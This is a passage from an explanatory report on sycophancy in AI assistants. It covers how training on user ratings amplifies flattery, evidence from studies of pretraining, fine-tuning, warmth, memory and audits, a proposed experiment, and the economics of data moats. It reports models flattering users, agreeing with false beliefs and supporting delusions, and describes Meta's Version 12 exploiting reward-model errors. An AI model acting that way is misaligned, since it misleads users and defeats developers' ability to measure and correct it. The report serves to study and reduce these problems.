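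Selecting answers is safer than training directly on a score, but it becomes less safe with each round if the developer trains the model on the selected answers. In the earlier example, picking the best of four replies could raise flattery from 10% to at most 34%. If the model learned to imitate the chosen replies and the developer again picked the best of four, flattery could rise to at most 81%.

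Meta optimised Version 12 too hard, and engagement among real users fell. The reward model scored Version 12's answers as better in 70.7% of users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of conversations with Meta's internal testers. Meta concluded that the version had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and set a rule that the share in users' conversations should stay below 65%. The evidence for that threshold is thin, because Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful of the eight. The gap between the user and tester figures looks like a better warning sign, since no other version had nearly as large a gap.

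The live test revealed version 12's faults because they made people use the product less. A version that gained users by flattering them would have passed. Meta does not list flattery among its main response measures. It does list preachiness and needless refusals, which it tried to reduce, and positive sentiment, which rose from 47% of answers in the first version to 56% in the last one before the public launch. Public users' ratings cannot explain that rise, because annotators supplied most of the feedback at that stage.

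Users' conversations also affected the model independently of ratings. Meta noticed that its models were using more and more emojis, and removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models imitate the style of the conversation so far, and the training conversations included earlier answers that were full of emojis. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through stored conversations, even when it no longer increases the reward.

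Fresh conversations were still valuable. Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one on requests from users of its latest version and the other on requests from users of earlier versions. The fresh requests produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's test data, but only 57.2% in October's. A rival that obtained a large store of old conversations would therefore benefit less from them than Meta does from its current users' conversations, though it could still hire annotators to judge new conversations.

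The most direct test of the claim about misalignment would be to keep one group of users on the original assistant for months, repeatedly retrain another group's assistant on that group's ratings, and measure flattery and false answers after every round. None of these companies has published such a trial. Meta's control group always received the previous version, so a slow change over eight rounds could look small in every weekly test.

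## Other causes of sycophancy and how to tell them apart

An assistant can flatter its users even if its developer never trains it on their ratings. It learns from human writing, in which people often agree with each other. Its developer may also train it to sound warm, instruct it to be supportive or let it remember what a user believes. Researchers can tell how much sycophancy the feedback loop causes only if they know how much would remain without it.

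### Before anyone rates an answer

Pretraining, a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) can both produce sycophancy, even though nobody rates the model's answers during either stage.

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM, a now-obsolete family of Google models. They told the models a user's view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asked for the model's own. Instruction tuning made the model with 8 billion parameters repeat the user's view 26% more often, and larger models repeated it more often than smaller ones. All but the smallest tuned model rejected nearly all absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user hadn't endorsed them, but the tuned models tended to accept them when the user had. Wei and colleagues suggested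 that the training data had not taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of three small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. One of its tests gives the models requests for advice and accounts of quarrels, and the score averages how often they validate the user, avoid direct guidance and accept the user's framing.

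| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the rise came from fine-tuning. Across this test and two others, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after fine-tuning came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check, when the rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

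Most of the sycophancy that these tests measure would therefore probably remain if companies stopped using user feedback. But the published recipes for these models don't include training on feedback from deployment, so the study can't show how much sycophancy that would add. Developers also often take fine-tuning examples from older assistants. If those assistants learned flattery from ratings, a new model can learn it from their examples without being trained on ratings itself.

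A model's average rate of giving way to users can also hide the effects of preference training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies of 30 open models. They supplied a moral verdict as if the model had given it, added an objection from the user, and measured how often the model gave way and changed the verdict. Most of the models already gave way before fine-tuning, and later training raised or lowered the average rate by a median of 11 percentage points. But the pattern of which questions a model gave way on mostly formed during that later training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the copy saved after preference training to predict where the released model would give way removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model built differently from the same base removed only 19%.

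Sycophancy also depends on the kind of pressure a model faces. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models that had only been pretrained already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor. These models mostly kept their answer when a user only objected to it, but every copy with further training changed its answer more often.

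Yao and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy begins. Whether a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly the user's suggestion influences it and how confident it was in its original answer. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's 30%. The log-odds in favour of its own answer are ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85, so a suggestion that lowers them by 1 changes the answer. If training changes the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the log-odds rise to 2.94 and the same suggestion no longer changes the answer. The model now looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion still shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

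### Annotators, voters and AI judges

People who rate answers favour agreement, but much of that agreement is warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used an automated grader to separate warranted agreement from the rest in three public datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The gaps were often largest where the user was right.

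When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own requests. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic dataset, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These results fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias towards agreement is greatest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They are only weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions to raters.

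Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each set of rules and on its opposite. Training for the values produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The researchers had picked values likely to increase unwarranted agreement, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

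### Warmth and instructions

A developer can make a model more sycophantic just by training it to sound warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the assistant's side to sound warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

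On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they said they were sad. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the harm came from the warmth rather than from fine-tuning.

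User feedback can make an assistant warmer, so warmth is not entirely a rival explanation for sycophancy. Meta's heart score, for example, made its assistant more cheerful. If ratings make an assistant warmer and warmth makes it less accurate, treating warmth as a separate cause would understate the effect of the ratings.

The system prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed two models to be warm, the results were weaker and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

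Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). An instruction to put truth above agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and a longer procedure for checking claims cut it to 1.42. A Gemini model did the scoring, so the differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. The differences are large enough that an unannounced change to an assistant's instructions could be mistaken for an effect of retraining.

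### Memory and long conversations

Memory can also make an assistant agree more with its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without this history. A memory profile, which summarises what the system has learned about a user, raised overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations, and 15% more when given artificial ones unrelated to the user.

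Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test of 14 models, using invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The increase therefore came from information about the user rather than from a longer prompt.

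These tests supplied the profile directly, whereas a product has to choose which memories to retrieve. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that existing memory systems often increase sycophancy, for example by retrieving outdated beliefs. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a stored belief or trait changes the answer to an unrelated question.

Long conversations also increase sycophancy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models gave in to the user more often over several rounds than in one. The real conversations in *PRISM-X* suggest that users drive much of this escalation, because a user's sycophancy predicted sycophancy in the model's next reply more strongly than the model's sycophancy predicted the user's.

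### Is sycophancy rising or falling?

The results of audits of successive releases depend on what the audits measure. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 requests for advice to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

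Newer models do much better on a narrower test. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat, and measured how agreement changed when the question became "Luna is the better choice, right?" The new wording raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, the effect went from a 7-point increase in Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point decrease in Sonnet 5.5. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also went from agreeing more with the new wording to agreeing less, and only DeepSeek models did not.

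The resistance depends heavily on wording. When users said they had settled on Luna and asked if it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Developers may have trained newer models on questions ending in "right?" without making them more independent in general. Parikh warns that such a fixed test could make sycophancy look eliminated when it isn't.

A company's newer model can do worse than its older one. Averaged over all of Keough's prompts and instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.94 and the best Gemini 3.0 model 1.42. OpenAI's models improved after GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, with another model playing the user. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per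 turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, bad advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 still rarely contradicted the user.

Overall, the crudest forms of sycophancy have declined since GPT-4o, but one-sided advice has not clearly changed. Averages also hide differences between subjects. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

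### What outsiders can infer

None of these audits groups developers by whether they train on user feedback, and few developers disclose enough to allow it. The available results show no simple pattern. OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings and Anthropic's policy allows it, yet their models are among the most resistant to "right?", while Parikh found no such resistance at any training stage of four open models. In the memory test, a Claude model and a GPT model were at opposite extremes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked to reduce sycophancy, and that work could easily outweigh any effect of the ratings.

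For the same reason, a fall in sycophancy during training does not rule out user feedback as a cause. In the earlier example of mixed rewards, training reduced flattery but left it about five times as common as it would have been without user ratings, and an auditor would see only the reduction.

Outsiders can measure how a version behaves, and can switch memory on and off to see how much it contributes. They cannot attribute a change between versions to one reward when the developer has also changed the data, the model's size and the system prompt. The measurements can also be unreliable. Researchers usually test models through the API, the interface for software developers, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour had reversed.

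Users' memories of how a model behaved can't replace audits. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as flattering. But OpenAI released its most notoriously flattering update in late April and withdrew it within days.

### An experiment that would isolate user feedback

Meta's comparison of three weights for the heart reward comes closest to a decisive test, but it covered only one round and did not measure agreement with false beliefs. A better experiment would be to train four versions of the same starting model, changing only the reward added to the usual ones.

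| Added reward | What a difference from the control would show |
|---|---|
| None (the control) | |
| Users' ratings | The total effect of adding user feedback |
| The same ratings, shuffled among the answers | The effect of weakening the existing rewards |
| Annotators' ratings of the same answers | The effect of preference training in general |

One way to identify the cause would be to train one version of an assistant on real user ratings and another on the same ratings shuffled among the responses. If only the first version became more sycophantic, the cause would be what users reward. If both became equally more sycophantic, the cause would be the weakening of older safeguards, which is how OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update.

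Each version would serve its own randomly assigned users for several months, and its next round of training would use answers and ratings only from those users' conversations. The company would keep the system prompt and memory settings identical. It would also have to release every new version that passed safety checks, regardless of how users reacted, because choosing releases by return rates would bring user feedback into the control group.

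Six rounds would give a rare habit time to spread, since rare flattery took four rounds to dominate in the earlier example. The company should also train each version three times from different random starts, because thousands of test answers from one model do not show whether training the same way again would produce the same behaviour. That makes 72 training runs, which would total about 660,000 chip-hours if each took as long as Meta's heart runs.

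The outcomes must be ones that users do not rate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised emails with an AI's help, and a grader scored the drafts without knowing which AI had helped or which draft came first. An accountant could judge bakery plans in the same way. To measure slower effects, researchers could follow *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which randomly assigned 1,400 people to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none, and measured changes in outcomes such as intellectual humility over three weeks.

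After every round, the researchers would also test each version on a private set of false claims, failed bookings and messages from apparently susceptible users, reworded each time. About 3,800 answers per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in unwarranted agreement from 10% to 12%, if the training runs varied little.

The company would need participants' consent and a rule for stopping early, because the experiment could cause the harm it is meant to detect. Researchers without a product could run a smaller version with an open model and volunteers, but would struggle to recruit enough of the susceptible users who may matter most.

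## When usage data protects the leading company

Chai and Meta both found that data from their users made their chatbots more engaging, which fits Greylock's prediction of a self-reinforcing lead. Economists who have modelled this cycle are more cautious, because a lead in data can be decisive or give no advantage at all.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one user

The main theory comes from *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020), a working paper whose final version appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023). It uses "data-enabled learning" to mean improving a product with data from its customers, and divides this into two kinds. In across-user learning, a company pools data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps does when it uses drivers' journeys to predict traffic.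 In within-user learning, a company uses one customer's history to improve the product for that customer, as a smart thermostat does.

AI assistants do both, the first through training on ratings and the second through memory.

Across-user learning improves the product even for people who have never tried it, so it helps the leading company win new customers. Within-user learning doesn't help win new customers, because they have no history with any company. But it gives existing customers a reason to stay, because they would have to start again with a company that has no data on them, and they lose more by leaving the longer they have stayed.

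Both differ from an ordinary network effect, in which people value a product because other people use it. A rival can often buy data, or make up for a shortage of it with a better algorithm, but it cannot buy the friends who make a messaging app useful. *Data-enabled learning*, an article by Hagiu and Wright for the economics consultancy Oxera, with which Wright is associated, adds that more data often stop being useful after a fairly small number of customers, whereas another friend on the app still adds something. Customers' choices are also less likely to depend on what they expect others to choose, since few of them think about how other people's data will improve a product.

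### How a company with less data can win

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in one period after another. Whichever makes the better offer gets all the customers in that period, along with their data. The value of company *i*'s product to a customer is

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the product's value without any customer data, Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the company has already served the customers, and fᵢ is its learning curve, the value it adds by learning from those customers.

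Each company is willing to lose money now to gain data that will bring in profits later. The most it will sacrifice is the difference between its future profits if it wins this period and if it loses. Hagiu and Wright start from the point where both companies have learned all they can and work backwards. They find that the entrant wins if s_E − s_I is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) · Σ δʲ [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)]

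where the sum runs over all periods *j* from 0 onwards, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight companies put on the next period's profits compared with this one's. Δ is the incumbent's lead from data, averaged over the future, on the assumption that each company would keep all the customers from now on. An entrant's prospects for learning therefore count as well as the data it already has. It can start behind and still win if its learning curve is steeper, or keeps rising for longer. The winner of the first period then pulls further ahead and wins every later one.

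The same condition determines which company wins under within-user learning, but the winner earns less because customers who foresee becoming tied to a company demand a better deal at the start.

The entrant's chances depend on being able to subsidise its customers. If both products had to be free, with no subsidies, customers under across-user learning would compare the products only as they are today. The entrant would then have to close the whole current gap between them, however fast it could learn.

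Hagiu and Wright measure value by what customers are willing to pay. If flattery makes people like an assistant more, that counts as learning in their model. Their result, that the company that creates the most value wins, therefore doesn't hold when an assistant's users misjudge what is good for them.

### The shape of the learning curve

Suppose that the quality an assistant gains from ratings is

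quality = 1 − exp(−n/k)

where *n* is the number of ratings and *k* determines how many it takes to learn. After *k* ratings the assistant has 63% of the possible quality, and after 3*k* it has 95%. The incumbent has 100 million ratings and the entrant has 10 million.

| k | Incumbent's quality | Entrant's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
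| 39 million | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If *k* is 10 million, the incumbent's tenfold lead in ratings makes its assistant clearly better. If *k* is 1 million, both companies have learned practically everything, so the incumbent's extra 90 million ratings add almost nothing. The lead also matters little if *k* is very large, because learning is then so slow that neither company has learned much. The gap between the two assistants is largest when *k* is about 39 million.

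Even a large gap may not last. With *k* at 10 million, the entrant needs only 20 million more ratings to reach a quality of 0.95. If the winner of each period collects 10 million ratings and δ is 0.9, Δ is about 0.055. An entrant that could afford the losses would then win with an underlying model just 0.055 better than the incumbent's, even though its product is 0.37 behind today because it has learned less from users. Without subsidies, its underlying model would have to be 0.37 better.

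Chai's results suggest a logarithmic curve, on which each tenfold increase in data brings about the same improvement. If so, a tenfold lead gives the same advantage however much data the companies have, whether it is 1,000 ratings against 100 or 100 million against 10 million.

The curve should also measure value to users, which can differ from accuracy. In *Is knowledge power?*, another Oxera article, Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems. These need a moderate amount of data to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%, but most of the value may come from that last improvement because mistakes can be fatal. Similarly, an assistant that people trust with their tax returns might gain a lot from its hundred-millionth rating if the ratings reveal rare mistakes, while one that drafts birthday messages would probably gain little.

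Hagiu and Wright argue in the same article that a leader cannot build a lasting advantage on data that go out of date quickly. This is true of data a company has already collected, but rapid ageing can make a lead in current users more important. Suppose *k* is 1 million and only a tenth of each company's ratings are recent enough to be useful. The incumbent then has 10 million useful ratings and a quality of 1.00, while the entrant has 1 million and a quality of 0.63. Their qualities would have been equal if old ratings had kept their value. Data can go stale quickly, as Meta found when a reward model for its AI characters became much less accurate within a month.

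### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have been learning from users for much longer than AI assistants have. When people click on the third result, they help the search engine rank results for the next person, and researchers have measured how valuable these clicks are.

For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of data, from its full record of past searches down to 0.1% of it, without changing its algorithm. People rated the results for a sample of 493 queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

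For the most popular 5% of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the rest, each typed about once a week on average, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and Google's results were much better. These rare queries made up 74% of the traffic. More data can therefore improve a search engine's results for most of what people ask, even when it no longer helps with popular queries like "weather Berlin".

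Google also has a larger index of web pages and may have a better algorithm for rare queries, so the experiment does not show that Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Germany's finance ministry funded the work, and one of the researchers, Jens Prüfer, had already argued for making dominant search engines share their data.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found data to be less valuable. They used Bing's internal records to estimate how the click-through rate (how often people click on a result) rises as a new query is repeated. The increase was close to logarithmic, with each doubling of searches adding roughly half a percentage point. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

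In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, such an improvement won Bing hardly any users, and Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9%. People don't seem to respond much to the quality of results. In a field experiment with 2,354 participants, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of those who had been offered money to use it. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, although the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to popular ones.

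Users' inexperience with Bing protected Google more than its data did. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. But a third of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone thought about which search engine to use, could switch without effort and knew how good both were.

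The paper's five authors have competing interests involving both Microsoft and Google. Three have worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. A fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both found diminishing returns to data, and Bing already had much more of it than Cliqz. More data would help a tiny search engine a great deal and an established one only a little. A company building web search for an AI assistant from scratch is closer to Cliqz's position.

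### Does the advantage carry over to assistants?

The European Commission thinks that usage data protects a leading company. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including chatbots that can search the web (European Commission, 2026). One aim, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, is to stop Google Search's advantage from extending to Google's own chatbots. In its full reasoning, as reported in PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, the Commission states that Google's chatbots are already better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe at finding and retrieving web content, and attributes this to the data Google has accumulated from searches.

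The Commission questioned Google and its competitors at length, so its view deserves weight. But it was justifying its own order, and PPC Land's account mentions no test that separates the effect of the data from other causes. The decision describes another possible cause, which is that nearly all websites let Google's crawler read their pages because they need to appear in its results, while many large sites admit only a few crawlers.

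Google disagrees. According to the *Summary of Google's oral representations*, it told the UK's competition regulator that data was no barrier to AI assistants, because they had grown rapidly, raised plenty of money and connected their models to current information. Google has an obvious interest in saying so. Both sides could be right, since an assistant can be worse at web search and still grow quickly. One company mentioned in the Commission's decision is building a search engine to answer about 80% of its traffic from its own index, which suggests it thinks closing the gap is expensive but possible.

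The valuable data in the Commission's argument came from web search, so the argument doesn't support the idea that the assistant with the most users becomes unbeatable. If ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of users, is still behind Google at web search, then conversations are no substitute for records of what people click on, even in enormous numbers. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar case in *Is knowledge power?*. When asked whether Google's data were a threat, the founder of a company that made an AI scheduling assistant replied that Google had no useful data, because none of its emails and calendars recorded people arranging meetings with an AI agent.

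Votes on assistants' answers are closer to the data at issue. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received about 30%. When the researchers added Arena data to a small model's training, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests roughly doubled. The Arena's operators objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided those wins. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells competing models. The experiment is good evidence that such data help a model do well on similar requests, but weaker evidence that they make it better in general.

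More direct evidence comes from Meta, which found that training its AI characters on fresh user requests produced a more engaging model than training on older ones. A rival could hire annotators as Meta did, but without users it would have no fresh requests for them to work on.

A large company can detect smaller differences in its A/B tests, but this advantage also has diminishing returns. With ten times as many ratings, it can detect differences about a third as large. A rival loses little by missing one tiny improvement, though the losses could add up over hundreds of tests.

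### Ways round the leader's data

The companies that now lead started without many users. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on contractors' judgements, and the published training methods for the open models that Yang and colleagues tracked include no feedback from deployment.

A newcomer can also build its product on an open-weight model. In late 2026 the best of these are some months behind the strongest closed models. In a 2024 talk, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu gave open models and large public datasets as reasons why data-enabled learning seldom makes a company unassailable. The leaders also have more chips, researchers and money, so usage data can account for only part of their lead. But the usual measures of that lead are tests of ability, which could miss an advantage in tone or in guessing what a user wants.

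Synthetic data are another substitute. Developers can have one model write requests and another judge the answers, or train against simulated users, who can provide unlimited ratings cheaply. These methods work best where a program can check the answer, and less well for learning what people like, since simulated users differ from real ones, as *PRISM-X* found.

Rivals can also learn from the leader's answers. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that customer data give little protection when everyone can see the resulting improvements. An assistant's improvements are visible in its answers. A competitor that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of ratings it never collected, along with any flattery that the ratings encouraged. But it doesn't learn which answers users disliked, and it gets these improvements only after the leader does.

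In speech recognition, such substitutes largely replaced the data each user had to provide. For years, users had to train dictation software on their own voices, which gave them a reason to stay with one product. Once developers could train the software on large existing collections of speech, it worked for new users with little or no voice training, and many companies could offer it.

Newcomers have also won users quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known abroad, released an app in January 2025 that topped Apple's US download chart within weeks. People can also use several assistants at once, even for the same question. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a customer uses only one company's product in each period, so the company not chosen learns nothing. If people use two assistants, the smaller company collects feedback without winning anyone away from the larger one.

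Downloads are weak evidence of lasting competition, though. Switching search engines is also easy, but the great majority of people never do it. An assistant preinstalled on a phone or built into office software could keep its users through habit, whether or not their data improve it.

The argument that usage data protects the leading company is stronger for specialised products whose users give clear and frequent signals. Hagiu contrasts search engines, where every click gives some evidence of what the user wanted, with chatbots, whose developers had to add rating buttons and choices between answers. Programming tools are more like search engines. Even so, a rival with a hundredth of Cursor's 400 million daily requests would still collect 120 million in a month, and the gains Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 were modest.

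### Memory and the cost of leaving

None of these substitutes gives a rival the information an assistant has stored about a particular user. After a year of conversations, the bakery owner's assistant may know the terms of her lease, her suppliers, her nut allergy and how she likes her letters worded.

Suppose that memory adds up to 0.2 to the quality of each conversation, and that an assistant learns about a user along the same kind of curve as before, with *k* equal to 20 conversations. The bakery owner has had 100 conversations with her assistant, so it has learned nearly all it can. A rival has a better underlying model, which adds 0.05 per conversation, but starts with no information about her. It will serve her worse for the first 28 conversations, and she will need about 80 to make up for the early loss. If she tries it for a week, she will probably conclude that it is worse.

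In this example, memory protects an inferior assistant only among its existing users, since people choosing their first assistant would pick the rival.

Companies may find it harder than individuals to switch AI providers. Hagiu's example is a business that adapts a version of ChatGPT to its own work. The adapted version improves as employees use it, and the provider does not add these improvements to its general model. It is unclear how the business could take the improvements with it if it switched to Anthropic, because the usage records contain the provider's data as well as its own.

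For individuals, the barrier to switching could be quite low. Much of what an assistant stores about a user is ordinary text that another company's model can read. A user could ask the old assistant for a summary of what it has stored and paste it into the new one. It would be harder to transfer years of conversations and files, reconnect other services, or notice what the summary had left out.

Direct evidence is lacking on how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory. The Bing experiment suggests that memory may not be the main reason. Of the participants who kept using Bing after the trial, 57% said they had got used to it. They formed that habit in two weeks, and a similar habit could keep people with an assistant that remembered nothing.

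Memory can also strengthen the effect of pooled data. Hagiu and Wright consider two free products that both start without data and learn in both ways. Because leaving one becomes costly, users want to choose the product that others will choose, so as to benefit from the others' data later. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, the entrant needs an underlying advantage of at least

δ · min(value of pooled learning, average value of personal learning)

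where the average gives more weight to earlier periods. With δ at 0.9, and values of 0.1 for pooled and 0.2 for personal learning, the entrant has to be 0.09 better. If pooled learning is worth only 0.02, it has to be just 0.018 better. Expectations cannot protect the incumbent much when either kind of learning adds little, and they don't protect it at all if users never think about what others will choose.

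Hagiu and Wright's theoretical finding is that across-user learning protects a leading company better than within-user learning when both have identical learning curves. Assistants don't meet this condition. Pooled ratings have many substitutes, and newcomers have built competitive assistants without them. But the only good substitute for a user's personal history is a copy of it, which the current provider might not make easy to obtain.

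For general-purpose assistants in 2026, memory is therefore a better supported barrier to competition than pooled usage data, although the evidence comes more from how the products work than from measurements of which users stay. Memory makes existing users harder to win over but does little to stop a newcomer from attracting new ones. In web search, pooled usage data is the better supported barrier, because experiments have measured its value for rare queries. The advantage there goes to the company with the most searches, even if another company's assistant has more users.

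## How competition for users affects the incentive to please them

If managers expect users' data to give their company a lasting lead over competitors, known as a data moat, they have a reason to keep people talking besides the money each conversation earns. Flattery might keep people talking, so pursuing a data moat could make an assistant more sycophantic even if the moat never appears.

### From time spent to market position

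The argument has four premises:

1. People who use an assistant more bring in more revenue.
2. They also produce more data about what users like.
3. The company expects those data to give it a lead that rivals cannot match.
4. Flattery makes people use the assistant more.

If all four are true, flattery brings a company both revenue and valuable data. Suppose an extra hour of use earns the company 2 cents from advertising and costs it 3 cents in computing. Counting only revenue and computing costs, the company loses 1 cent by prolonging the conversation. If it values the data from that hour at 4 cents, it gains 3 cents overall.

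More use increases revenue only under some pricing models. It certainly produces more data, but the data may not be very useful. For example, an evening spent consoling a user about a divorce teaches the company nothing about how to fix code. The evidence for a lasting lead in general-purpose assistants is weak, but Greylock's prediction shows that some investors expect one.

The evidence that flattery increases use is mixed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants said they were more likely to return to an approving model. OpenAI's test users did return more often to the version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew in April 2025. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more flattery than assistants already provide.

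### Whether rivalry rewards or punishes flattery

One prediction is that competition pushes every company towards flattery, because users who dislike being corrected can switch to a rival. The opposite prediction is that competition discourages flattery, because users who get bad work can also switch. Both depend on competition making users more likely to leave, but they differ on the reason users would leave.

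In an invented example, an assistant praises a user's work and ignores a mistake in it. The praise makes her 2 percentage points more likely to keep using the assistant, but discovering the mistake makes her 20 points less likely to. Flattery therefore increases retention only if users discover fewer than one in ten such mistakes. Among programmers who discover 80% of them, retention falls by 14 points (2 − 16). Among tenants who discover 5% of the mistakes in advice about a lease, it rises by 1 point (2 − 1).

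If a new rival makes users twice as ready to leave for either reason, flattering the programmers loses 28 points and flattering the tenants gains 2. Both effects are larger than before, but the better strategy for each group is the same.

| Use | When users discover mistakes | Likely effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Often never, and many users come for affirmation | More flattery |
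| Personal advice | After months, if at all | More flattery, up to the point where it annoys people |
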